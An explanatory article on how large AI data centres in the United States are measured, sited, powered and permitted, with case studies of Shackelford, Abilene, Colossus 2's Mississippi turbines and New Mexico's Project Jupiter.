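# Siting of large AI data centres on federal and private land in the United States

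## What a large AI data centre is and what its gigawatts measure

An AI data centre is a building or group of buildings full of specialised computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest in the United States each draw about as much electricity as a city, so developers look for places where they can get that much power quickly. Most of the big sites built so far stand on private land. Since 2025 the federal government has also offered Energy Department sites, military bases and public land in the West. Companies and agencies describe nearly all of these projects in gigawatts. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), enough to power around a million American homes. However, a figure in gigawatts can refer to any of several different quantities, and can include buildings that do not yet exist.

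### The parts of a campus

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of large AI data centres, defines a data centre as one or more buildings that are near each other, share a hardware owner or operator, and run chips made for AI. As a rule of thumb, it treats buildings less than 10 km apart as near each other.

The chips sit in racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 AI processors and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air alone does not remove that much heat efficiently, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and equipment outside the building releases it. Cooling towers do this by evaporating water. Air-cooled chillers instead draw outside air over refrigerant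 coils, which saves water but uses more electricity.

A substation connects the site to the grid and lowers the voltage. Rows of diesel generators beside the buildings provide backup power if the main supply fails. Many new campuses also generate power on site, usually with gas turbines or engines. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, attributes the growing use of on-site gas to a shortage of grid connections.

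### The parties and the land

Several companies usually share a campus. The landowner sells or leases the land. The developer builds and usually owns the site, and a power supplier provides the electricity, either as a utility or by running generators on the campus. The chips may belong to another company. The tenant rents the buildings or the computing capacity inside them.

A campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has a different company in almost every role. Cleanview's project profile, *Stargate Frontier*, lists Vantage Data Centers as developer, VoltaGrid as builder and operator of the gas plant, and Energy Transfer as gas supplier. Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026). (Stargate is the data centre programme of OpenAI, Oracle and the investor SoftBank.) This split also affects the cost figures. Vantage put its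 own investment at over $25 billion, while Epoch AI estimates $53 billion for the whole site, including the computers.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns both the site and the chips at Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor as users alongside SpaceXAI.

The land can have four kinds of owner. Private land belongs to a person or company, and a developer can buy it, lease it or take an option on it by ordinary contract. Federal land belongs to the United States, and the agency that manages it decides, within federal law, whether anyone may build there. State trust land is mostly land that Congress granted to the states when they joined the Union, and the states manage it to earn money for schools and other public beneficiaries. Municipal land belongs to a city or another local body. One campus can span several kinds of land. If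 the computer halls stand on private land but a pipeline or power line reaches them across federal land, the developer needs permission from each owner. Shackelford appears to be entirely on private land. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) for Building 4 describes a privately funded project "on private land for private use". Colossus 2 crosses a state line, with its gas turbines just inside Mississippi, possibly because the company expected faster approval there.

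### IT power and total facility power

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment alone can draw. Total facility power is IT power plus cooling, power conversion losses and lighting. The ratio between them is the peak PUE, short for power usage effectiveness:

peak PUE = total facility power capacity ÷ IT power capacity

Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless evidence from the site points to another value. Ordinary PUE is based on energy use over a period, and it tends to be lower than peak PUE because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google's data centres averaged 1.09 in 2025. Multiplying a site's IT power by an annual average like that would probably understate how much power the site can draw on a summer afternoon.

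The Shackelford County campus in Texas can correctly be described as either 1.4 GW or 2.0 GW. The developer's page, Vantage Data Centers' *Shackelford County (Frontier)*, gives 1.4 GW of "critical IT load", the power for computing equipment, across ten buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists the same ten buildings at 2.0 GW, the peak power for the whole site, including cooling. Epoch AI multiplied Vantage's figure by a peak PUE of 1.4, which gives 1.96 GW. That PUE allows for the Texas heat and for a closed-loop cooling system, which evaporates no water but is less efficient. Public statements often don't specify which power they measure. Vantage's August 2025 announcement of the campus led with "1.4 gigawatts of capacity", and only an executive's remark further down tied the number to computing.

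A third figure for Shackelford, its generating capacity, comes from the air permit filing. Cleanview counts up to 620 gas engines there, with a combined capacity of about 2.58 GW. The campus has no public plan to connect to the grid, so it needs spare engines for when others are down, and some surplus over 2 GW is expected. Dividing 2.58 by 1.4 gives 1.84, but this ratio does not measure cooling efficiency.

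Some figures cover less than IT power. In the filing for its share listing, SpaceX described the first cluster at Colossus 2 as having about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI interprets this as the power of the AI servers alone and estimates the IT power, which includes networking and other equipment, at 239 MW. According to Ostrovsky, the chips themselves use less than half of the power an AI data centre consumes.

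Mixing total facility power with IT power can hide growth. Estimated IT power at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, rose by almost half between April and late October 2026, from 421 MW to the 618 MW shown in Epoch AI's database. But in April Epoch AI gave the campus's operating capacity as 0.6 GW, which measured total facility power. Comparing that figure with the 618 MW of IT power in October would make capacity appear almost unchanged.

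These figures are all capacities, and a site rarely runs at its limit. Epoch AI estimates that idle time and maintenance keep average consumption at 60 to 80% of capacity, so a finished 2 GW campus would draw 1.2 to 1.6 GW on average.

### Computing capacity and the H100-equivalent

Megawatts do not measure how much computing a site can do, because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI measures this in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a widely used AI processor) that would match the site's peak rate of 8-bit operations. It chose 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format, because it believes most of the largest training runs use it. One H100 counts as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Peak rates come from manufacturers' data sheets, so they are theoretical maximums rather than measurements of work done.

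Epoch AI's latest ranking has these five sites at the top. The last column divides computing capacity by IT power.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1.2 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 0.8 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1.2 |
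| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1.1 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1.2 |

New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic and fills with its own Trainium chips, has a quarter more power than Abilene but about a fifth less computing capacity. For unbuilt sites, forecasts in H100-equivalents are also less certain than forecasts of power, because they depend on guessing which chips will be installed. Between April and July 2026, Epoch AI lowered its forecast for Shackelford from 4.2 million H100-equivalents to 3.6 million, while its forecast of IT power stayed at 1.4 GW.

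### How fast the largest sites are growing

In August 2024 the largest AI data centre was Google's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, with 237 MW of IT power. In June 2026 it was Colossus 2, with 946 MW. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the six records set in that period and found that the maximum doubled every ten months, with a 90% confidence interval of 8 to 13 months. The sample is small, and in two of the six cases New Carlisle broke its own record. Colossus 2 has since reached 1,246 MW. Growth from the first record to this latest figure equals one doubling every eleven or twelve months, which is slower than the fitted trend but within its confidence interval.

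Computing capacity has grown faster. Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that the record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The leading sites of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Colossus 2 now has almost fifteen times that.

The order at the top changes from month to month. New Carlisle went from 910 to 1,037 MW on 19 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, and still ranked first on 6 November in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI expects about 80% of its capacity estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, a margin larger than the gap between the top two sites.

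The largest planned site in the database is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which is due to reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. That is about half of what the ten-month trend predicts for that date. The other two record-size sites due in 2028 fall short by a similar margin. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence of a slowdown, since construction dates and sizes that far ahead are uncertain.

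The 99 sites in the database, most of them in the United States, together have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of total facility power. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is about 11 GW. Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79%.

### The stages of a project

Between an announcement and a working data centre lie several stages, and each of them settles less than it may seem to.

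| Stage | What it shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | A company or agency intends to build, usually at a stated capacity | Whether it has land, power, money or a tenant |
| Site control | The developer owns the land, or holds a lease or option that lets it build | Whether regulators will approve the project and how it will get power |
| Permits | Regulators have approved specific buildings or equipment | Whether the developer will install all of it, and when |
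| Land clearing | Physical work has begun | How many buildings will follow |
| Shell | A particular building has its frame, walls and roof | Whether it has cooling, power or chips |
| Cooling and electrical equipment | The building could support roughly a known load | Whether the equipment is connected and the chips are in place |
| Energised | Electricity reaches the building | Whether the computers are running |
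| Operating | Computing equipment is running | Who uses it, and how much of the capacity |

These stages give three measures of capacity. Announced capacity is the power a company or agency says a site will have. Capacity under construction is the power of buildings where physical work has demonstrably begun. Operating capacity is the power of buildings energised and running computing equipment.

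The stages do not always come in this order. Epoch AI dates land clearing at Shackelford to 1 August 2025, more than two weeks before Vantage announced the campus. Cleanview dates it to September, but Vantage said in its August announcement that construction had already begun, which supports the earlier date. The buildings on a campus can also go through the stages at different times. Building 4 has a listed start date of September 2025, while a separate filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists a start date of November 2026 for Building 7, with completion in April 2028. A 1.4 GW campus can therefore be described as "under construction" when work has started on only part of it.

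Misunderstanding is most likely between the shell and operating stages. Epoch AI normally assumes that interior work, racks and networking will take 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, and it assumes a longer gap if it sees no cooling or power equipment. By Cleanview's dates, the first shell at Abilene was complete six months after land clearing, and the first 200 MW went live about nine months later. Companies also differ in whether they call a site "operational" when it first draws power or when a computing cluster comes online.

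Vantage aims to finish the first Shackelford building and hand it over to the tenant in the second half of 2026. In April 2026, Cleanview saw five buildings under construction in satellite images but no generating equipment, and it expected first power between late 2026 and the second quarter of 2027. Epoch AI estimates a later date, August 2027, which allows six months for installation and testing after the February 2027 completion date in the state filing.

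## How companies choose and secure private sites

A company planning a gigawatt campus usually works out first when it can get power, then checks whether the land and permits will let it use that power in time. On 30 January 2025, OpenAI published unusually detailed requirements in its *Request for Proposals (RFP) for Large AI Data Center Projects*, which invited landowners, utilities and developers to offer sites for Stargate. The company was looking across 16 states, according to Fortune (2025), and wanted five to ten campuses of at least 1 GW each, according to Data Center Dynamics. *OpenAI Stargate Builds the Power Backbone for AI* (Ticong, 2025) reported that OpenAI had reviewed roughly 800 proposals by October 2025.

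OpenAI's request gave two different deadlines for proposals, 28 February and 10 March, and even the later one left bidders less than six weeks. OpenAI preferred proposals with a preliminary site design and a draft schedule for each data hall. Few landowners could produce those from scratch in that time, so the process favoured developers who already held land and had begun talks with a utility. OpenAI planned to choose sites by 11 April.

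### What buyers ask of a site

**Power.** OpenAI asked for a one-page summary of each site's maximum power and how much would be available in the first quarters of 2027 and 2028. It also asked for evidence of a partnership with a utility to supply the electricity and connect the site. A site that could not have 2 GW until 2032 would have compared poorly. Such late dates are common. Connecting a data centre to the grid can take as long as seven years, according to Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*. A late connection date therefore rules a site out unless the developer can generate power there.

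Developers want land in one block because a single owner in the middle who refuses to sell can spoil the layout. OpenAI set no minimum acreage, but it asked for "large contiguous power footprints" and for a description of features such as wetlands and hills. Filling wetlands can require a federal permit, and steep ground adds months of earthmoving. Vantage says its Shackelford campus has 1,200 acres for 1.4 GW of IT power. Besides the computer halls, a campus of that size needs room for substations, cooling equipment and often a power plant.

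A high-voltage line beside a data centre site helps only if the line and the power stations supplying it have spare capacity. OpenAI asked bidders for the timing of any grid upgrades and new generation. If grid power would take too long to arrive, the alternative is to generate electricity with gas from a large pipeline. A site with neither transmission nor gas is hard to use. Old power plant sites are attractive because they usually have both connections already.

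OpenAI wanted bidders to coordinate with at least two major fibre suppliers, so that a single cut cable would not disconnect the campus. Laying fibre takes far less time than building power transmission lines, so a lack of fibre seldom rules out a site by itself.

**Water and climate.** Bidders had to explain how the site would get water and how they would limit flood and fire risk. A dry site can still work with closed-loop cooling, but that uses more electricity, as at Shackelford.

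**Taxes.** OpenAI listed good use of incentives among its criteria for judging proposals. The two most important kinds are property tax abatements, which reduce the yearly tax on buildings and equipment, and sales tax exemptions, which cover purchases, including computers that the owner will replace every few years. At Shackelford, Epoch AI's estimate for the whole site exceeds Vantage's investment by about $28 billion, most of it presumably for computers. Texas's 6.25% state sales tax on that amount would be $1.75 billion, though the state exempts qualifying data centres.

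In Abilene, the city and Taylor County agreed to abate 85% of their property tax on the project. For each $1 billion of new value, they would tax $150 million while the abatement lasted. Under Chapter 312 of the Texas Tax Code, such an agreement can last at most ten years and applies only to value above the level in the year of signing. It must also let the local government recover the lost tax if the owner fails to build what it promised. School districts may not take part.

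**Zoning.** OpenAI asked for evidence of "strong community and municipal engagement". Farmland commonly needs a rezoning vote, and a refusal can end the project or send it to court. Land already zoned for industry doesn't need this vote. Texas counties generally cannot zone land outside cities, so many rural sites there don't need rezoning.

### How developers secure the land

An option is the cheapest way for a developer to hold land while finding out whether it suits a data centre. The developer pays the owner a fee for the right to buy or lease at an agreed price before a set date. In the meantime it tests the ground, applies to the utility for power and seeks any rezoning it needs. If the site proves unsuitable, the developer lets the option lapse and loses only the fee and the cost of the studies. A developer who needs land from a dozen families can take options from all of them and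 buy once the last has signed. Options also create deadlines. OpenAI asked bidders to list any critical dates in the first half of 2025, and gave the expiry of a contract as an example.

Developers increasingly need some kind of claim on the land before they can join the queue to connect large loads to the grid. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires anyone seeking a new connection of 75 MW or more to demonstrate site control.

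Buyers often purchase through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. This can keep sellers from raising the price, and it holds the property and its liabilities in a separate company. The land for Colossus 2's gas turbines belongs to MZX Tech LLC, a Wyoming company that xAI wholly owns, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026). The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing both companies over the turbines. In Louisiana, Meta worked through Laidley LLC.

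In a build-to-suit lease, the tenant commits to rent a building before it exists, and the developer designs it to the tenant's needs. The developer can then borrow against the promised rent, so the tenant avoids paying for construction up front and the lenders depend on the tenant's credit. Crusoe, the company building the Abilene campus, did this with Oracle, which agreed to a lease of about 15 years.

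Lease terms can be much shorter. In October 2025 Meta put Hyperion, its Louisiana campus, into a joint venture owned 80% by funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl and 20% by Meta. Meta rents the buildings back for an initial four years, with options to extend. It also promised to pay the investors if it leaves when the buildings are worth less than an agreed amount.

Other developers assemble land and power before they have a tenant. They risk finding none, but they can offer a site sooner to a company in a hurry. OpenAI's request allowed this and most other arrangements, since bidders could name different owners for the land, the building shell, the substation, the generators and the computers.

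### Why many sites generate their own power

The main reason is time. AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, according to a Cleanview estimate cited in Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. At that rate, a 1 GW site that opens three years early takes in at least $30 billion more.

The generators are cheap compared with these sums. At an illustrative price of $2,500 per kilowatt for gas equipment, a 1 GW plant would cost $2.5 billion before fuel, about a quarter of one year's revenue. A campus without a grid connection also needs spare generators, which could raise the cost by half or more.

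Plans for data centres to generate their own power have grown quickly. In February 2026 Cleanview counted 46 data centres with such plans, totalling 56 GW. It later counted around 60, with 97 GW of on-site generation, according to Gulf News' *AI data centers drive off-grid gas boom, rivaling Mexico’s power capacity*. Running those plants would emit more than 200 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, even on very conservative assumptions. Much of this capacity may never be built. In March 2026 the research firm BloombergNEF found about 114 GW of on-site gas power planned worldwide, with almost 90% of the projects in the United States, but only 2 GW operating, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

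The most efficient gas plants, combined-cycle turbines, also have long lead times and are largely unavailable, according to Cleanview. Its *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes some developers turning instead to turbines on truck trailers or to old Boeing 747 engines. These substitutes arrive sooner but generally burn more gas for each unit of electricity.

A data centre that generates power on site must also deal with air regulation, which one running on grid power largely leaves to the utility. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a plant of this kind that could emit 250 tons or more a year of a regulated pollutant needs a permit before construction starts. The applicant must model the effect on local air, install the best available pollution controls and go through public comment. The 250-ton threshold applies where the air meets federal standards. Where it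 doesn't, thresholds are lower and a new plant must usually pay for emission cuts elsewhere, so dirty air can count against a site. The critical pollutant for gas turbines is usually nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. OpenAI asked bidders to describe their pollution controls and named selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust.

### The Colossus 2 turbines in Mississippi

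xAI, part of SpaceX since February 2026 and now called SpaceXAI, tried to get the power without waiting for the permit. The grid could not supply Colossus 2 on the company's schedule, as Gaffney reports. The company's turbines stand just over the state line from Memphis, in Southaven, Mississippi, on a former Duke Energy power plant site, according to Oladimeji (2026), in *Musk’s xAI Approved for 41 Natural gas Turbines in Mississippi*.

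MZX Tech bought the property in July 2025. On 25 July an xAI vice president wrote to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about using portable turbines there. Four days later the department replied that they needed no permit, because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months. By the NAACP's account, the first three turbines were on site on 1 August. The fleet then grew:

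| Date | Turbines on site | Generating capacity | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | 3 | not stated | NAACP, from company emails |
| 31 October 2025 | 18 | 400.5 MW | NAACP, from emails and aerial photographs |
| 3 January 2026 | 27 | 495 MW | NAACP, from emails and aerial photographs |
| May 2026 | 46 | not stated | Rozier |
| July 2026 | 69 | about 1,775 MW | Rozier; Gaffney for the capacity |

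The July capacity was close to the 2 GW that BloombergNEF had found operating at all the world's data centres in March. According to Rozier (2026), in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, xAI did not notify the state before adding turbines, and the department said in May that the company did not have to.

Mississippi Free Press reported that the state's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines at the site in March 2026. Together they would generate 1.2 GW. The approval did not cover the temporary turbines. It came a week after an xAI official discussed the project at the White House (Wittenberg, 2026, *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*).

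The NAACP sued in April over the 27 turbines it then knew of. It estimated that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the permit threshold. The estimate comes from a party to the case, but it could be much too high and the turbines' potential emissions would still exceed the threshold. The main dispute is whether the turbines count as "mobile". The NAACP cited federal rules that can treat a turbine as stationary even when it is mounted on a vehicle, as long as it does not move while running. It also argued that the concrete pads, transformers and gas lines showed that the turbines were meant to stay.

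Around June, the Justice Department sided with the company, asking to join the case and have it dismissed. It argued that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it also argued that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had used its discretion to reject the NAACP's theory, and that the Constitution reserves such decisions to the executive branch. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, refers in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* to an earlier EPA ruling that such turbines do require permits before they run.

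On 30 July 2026 Mississippi and the company agreed on a schedule to retire all 69 turbines, starting on 18 August and ending by 14 July 2027. Because the permanent turbines were late, the state let 13 run past 12 months, three of them by as much as five months. The exemption had depended on each turbine leaving within a year, so this undercut the state's reasoning. Environmental groups objected that the order allowed illegal pollution for another year, according to the Memphis Flyer. By the end of August the company said it had powered down 11 turbines (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*).

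The court has so far ruled for the NAACP. It refused the Justice Department's request on 19 October. On 30 October Judge Debra M. Brown refused to dismiss the suit (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She found that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that the state's contrary view did not bind the court. She also rejected the company's claim that citizen lawsuits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional.

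The case is continuing, and its possible outcomes include financial penalties and an order to stop the turbines. The order would probably be more costly. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for one violation lasting a year. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum for the year would exceed $1 billion. At Cleanview's rate, 495 MW of data centre capacity would earn around $5 billion over the same period.

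### What decided three sites

Abilene's deciding advantage was a head start on power. Lancium, an energy and computing company, had planned a large campus there before the AI boom, for uses such as bitcoin mining that could use cheap West Texas wind power. When AI companies came looking for sites in 2024, Lancium already had land and an advanced grid connection, so Crusoe could begin building for Oracle within months. Crusoe still added a gas plant of about 360 MW on site. The tax abatement made Abilene cheaper, but many Texas towns could have offered one, while few had a comparable grid connection.

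The developer Related Digital plans a campus for Oracle and OpenAI on farmland in Saline Township, Michigan, near Ann Arbor. The site's main advantage was that the utility, DTE, said it could supply about 1.4 GW largely from existing power stations, with new batteries to cover the peaks. In March 2026 state regulators approved nearly 1.4 GW of storage contracts for DTE to help power an Oracle data centre, according to S&P Global. This is probably the Saline project, since the size and the companies match. Because batteries only store electricity, the plan works only if DTE's other plants have energy to spare outside peak hours. Zoning nearly stopped the project, which went ahead after the developer sued the township and settled.

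Land was a bigger factor in the choice of site for Meta's Hyperion data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana. The state had owned much of the 2,250-acre site, known as Franklin Farm, for years and had hoped to attract a car factory. Meta therefore found a large, flat site with a seller that wanted an industrial buyer. Louisiana also passed a sales tax exemption for data centre equipment in 2024, the year Meta announced the project.

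The site did not have enough power, so the utility, Entergy, is building gas plants and other infrastructure for Meta at a cost of roughly $20 billion. Entergy had given assurances that Meta would cover the costs, but at a hearing on 7 October 2026 an Entergy executive acknowledged that ordinary customers could end up paying part of the bill (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*). This could happen if Meta left early, or even if it stayed for its full 20-year power agreement, because some of the plants would not yet be paid off. Entergy still expects the project to save its other customers $4 billion over two decades, but the executive conceded that the savings are not guaranteed.

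## Local approval and opposition on private land

A developer with a site and a source of power still needs permission to build. On private land, several bodies, most of them local or state, share that decision, and each considers only part of the project. A county commission, for example, can approve the land use without deciding whether the project's power plant may run. Opponents who lose before one body can therefore try again before the next.

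### The approvals a private site needs

The names and details vary by state, but a large campus usually needs most of these:

| Approval | Who usually decides | Where the public can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning | City council or county commission, advised by a planning commission | Hearings before the vote, lawsuits and, in some places, a referendum |
| Special-use permit | Planning commission, zoning board or elected council | A hearing, where neighbours can ask for conditions on noise or height, and then an appeal |
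| Building permits | Local or state building officials | Little formal role |
| Air permit | State environmental agency or local air district | Written comments, sometimes a hearing, and an appeal |
| Water | State water agency for a well, city or water company for piped supply | Protests against a new water right, or council meetings |
| Utility agreement | The utility, often with approval from the state utility commission | Groups can join the commission's case and question witnesses |
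| Crossing state land | State land office | Varies by state |
| Crossing federal land | The agency that manages the land | Comments during environmental review |
| Interstate gas pipeline | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Comments, protests and formal intervention |

Rezoning usually gives opponents their best chance, because council members have wide discretion to reject a data centre as wrong for a site. They have less discretion over a special-use permit, since the zoning rules already allow the use if it meets certain conditions. Building officials have almost none, and must approve plans that meet the code.

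Air permits are also technical decisions, but the public has a larger role in them. In New Mexico, the regulator analyses the application and then takes comments for 30 days, according to a letter from the New Mexico Environment Department (2026). It holds a hearing if its secretary finds significant public interest. Anyone interested can present evidence and question witnesses at the hearing.

### Project Jupiter's two gas plants

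That letter concerned Project Jupiter, a campus under construction at Santa Teresa in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. STACK Infrastructure is developing it, Oracle is the tenant and OpenAI is to use the computers. In September 2025 the county commission voted 4–1 to support it with up to $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds, which mainly reduce property tax. Under the public schedule, construction was to start in late 2025 and operation in late 2026.

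The campus was to run on two gas-fired microgrids (small power systems that can work without the main grid), called East and West. In November 2025 Acoma LLC applied for a separate air permit for each. It asked for a limit of 248.90 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at East and 249.97 tons at West. At 250 tons, a plant would need the stricter federal permit that the NAACP says the Colossus 2 turbines should have had.

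A company can lawfully stay under the threshold by accepting a cap on its emissions, as long as the regulator can enforce the cap. In December the state replied that East could emit up to 521 tons and West up to 388, and it considered the requested limits too close to the threshold to enforce, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. Acoma had also not settled on its equipment. The 34 turbines at West were to be a mix of two models, "depending on availability for purchase".

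Splitting the power supply in two mattered as much as the caps. Federal rules generally treat plants as one source if they are next to each other, belong to the same industry and are under common control. The two requested limits totalled 498.87 tons, almost twice the threshold.

The state accepted the applications as complete in January 2026, which meant only that it had enough information to review them. The New Mexico Environmental Law Center had complained that Acoma redacted large parts of the applications, leaving the public with less information than the state. The centre also asked for more than the standard 30 days to comment (Buffalo's Fire, 2025, *NM Environmental Law Center calls for greater access*). By late March the state had received more than 7,000 comments. It ordered a hearing and moved its decision from 22 April to 21 July (Prokop, 2026, *NM environment officials will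 hold public hearing on Project Jupiter air permits*).

The developers withdrew both applications on 27 April and applied to use fuel cells from Bloom Energy instead. Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it, so they produce little nitrogen oxide. The new target was about 37 tons a year, 93% below the two original limits combined. Oracle's *We've overhauled Project Jupiter's power plan* (2026) presented the change as a response to the community and said it would also cut water use. Knuhtsen and colleagues say the developers switched because they could not get permits for the turbines in time. Both explanations may be true, since the comments had helped cause the delay.

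The switch to fuel cells dealt with the 250-ton problem but left the climate objection largely in place, because fuel cells running on natural gas still release carbon dioxide. In July, *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (D'Ammassa, 2026) put the campus's projected greenhouse gas emissions at 10.1 million tons a year, about twice those of Albuquerque. *Oracle's renewable energy plan raises questions over Project Jupiter emissions, local benefits* (Willis, 2026) later gave a figure of 8.8 million tons. The lower figure fits the planned gas supply, which would produce about 8.5 million tons a year if the campus used all of it. Under a 2014 US Supreme Court ruling, greenhouse gases alone do not trigger the stricter federal permit.

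### The pipeline and the state trust land

The fuel cells would need up to 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, all from one unbuilt pipeline. A dekatherm is a million British thermal units, about what an American home uses in a few days of winter heating. Transwestern, part of Energy Transfer, had agreed in September 2025 to have the pipeline in service by 15 August 2026.

To meet that date, Transwestern applied to FERC in January 2026 under a "blanket certificate", which lets a pipeline company build smaller projects without a full review unless a protest is filed and stays unresolved. On 20 March the New Mexico State Land Office refused a right of way across state trust land. It was acting as a landowner, so it could refuse even if the pipeline met every environmental rule. On 13 April FERC staff filed a protest because the state's historic preservation office had not signed off on the route.

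Transwestern failed to resolve the protest within the 30 days allowed. On 15 May FERC opened a full review under Section 7 of the Natural Gas Act and asked for an analysis of routes that avoid state land. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, Transwestern replied under oath that no such route was viable.

The state's refusal may not be final. A company with a FERC certificate can take the land it needs through eminent domain, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that this power extends to state-owned land. But the company must first get the certificate. In October New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called FERC's review of the pipeline "inadequate" (Bowling 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*).

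### The dispute over the air hearing

New Energy Economy, a clean energy group in Santa Fe, also used the missing pipeline to argue against the air permit, saying that the state should not hold a hearing on a gas-fed power plant with no authorised supply of gas.

The state first planned the hearing for 19 October. Lawyers for Yucca Growth Infrastructure, the developer now applying for the permit, objected that this left too little time before the state's decision deadline of 23 November. One of them, arguing for a faster schedule, said the company would lose $325 million a month from November, according to States Newsroom. The hearing officer moved the hearing to 14 September. Opponents tried to disqualify him for bias, and he later recused himself.

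In August the New Mexico Supreme Court paused Project Jupiter's air permit proceeding and suspended an emergency authorisation to use water from a new well for construction (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court puts Project Jupiter air proceeding, emergency well authorization*). The Center for Biological Diversity had argued that the State Engineer, who controls water rights, broke the law by approving the well without a public hearing. The attorney general supported both challenges. On 17 September the court rejected both challenges and let permitting resume (KSFR, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*). The opponents had held up the air permit for several weeks.

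The state set a new hearing for 7 December. On 5 November, Willis (2026) reported in *Project Jupiter developer waives air permit deadline* that Yucca had revised its application and given up its right to a decision by 23 November. Yucca and the state jointly asked to postpone the hearing. Gentin (2026) reported in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* that this was the first time the developers had sought a delay.

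### When Jupiter could open

On 10 June 2026 Oracle told investors that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. Eight days later Knuhtsen and colleagues published an estimate of 2029 for first power, based on the pipeline's filings at FERC and their own construction timelines.

The later estimate now looks more likely. In October, crews were working on the cooling equipment but had not started on the microgrid (Gentin 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). In early November, the finished buildings had no power. To open by the end of June 2027, the developers would have to obtain the air permit, get the pipeline approved and built, and install the fuel cells, all in less than eight months.

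Oracle has prepared for a delay. It issued a force majeure notice, which can excuse a company from a contract it cannot perform because of events outside its control, according to Utility Dive, quoted in The Week's *Data centers: A physical drag on the AI boom* (2026). In September it warned its partners on the project that power might arrive late but kept the existing start date, according to *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026).

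Oracle's fallback is to buy power from the grid, which could require another county review (Willis, 2026, *Oracle says Project Jupiter could turn to grid power*). Project Jupiter would probably still miss its 2027 date, because large grid connections take a long time. The 2029 estimate is uncertain because it comes from one firm and depends heavily on how quickly FERC acts.

### What opponents and developers argue

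Across the country, opponents worry mainly about electricity supply, the environment and the cost of living, while supporters point to jobs and tax revenue, according to S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes*. People have made all of these arguments about Jupiter.

Oracle says it has awarded more than $994 million in contracts in New Mexico (Lopez, 2026, *Oracle awards nearly $1 billion in contracts to New Mexico businesses*). It also promises public revenue and investment in the community. Yucca's lawyer warned that delay would lead to the loss of local jobs, including jobs for young union workers. Construction contracts are a benefit, but they end once the data centre is built, and running it takes far fewer people than building it.

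Oracle estimates that Project Jupiter will use about 13.5 million gallons of water for cooling and fuel cells over 15 years, nearly 11 million of it to fill the systems at the start (Willis, 2026, *Oracle says Project Jupiter will use about 13.5 million gallons*). The remaining 2.5 million gallons average about 170,000 a year, roughly what one or two American households use. If the figure is right, cooling this campus would put little strain on a desert county's water supply. Some residents don't believe the developers' assurances (Burnett, 2026, *Worries over water as a giant data center moves*). The dispute over the well was about water for construction, which Oracle's figure does not include.

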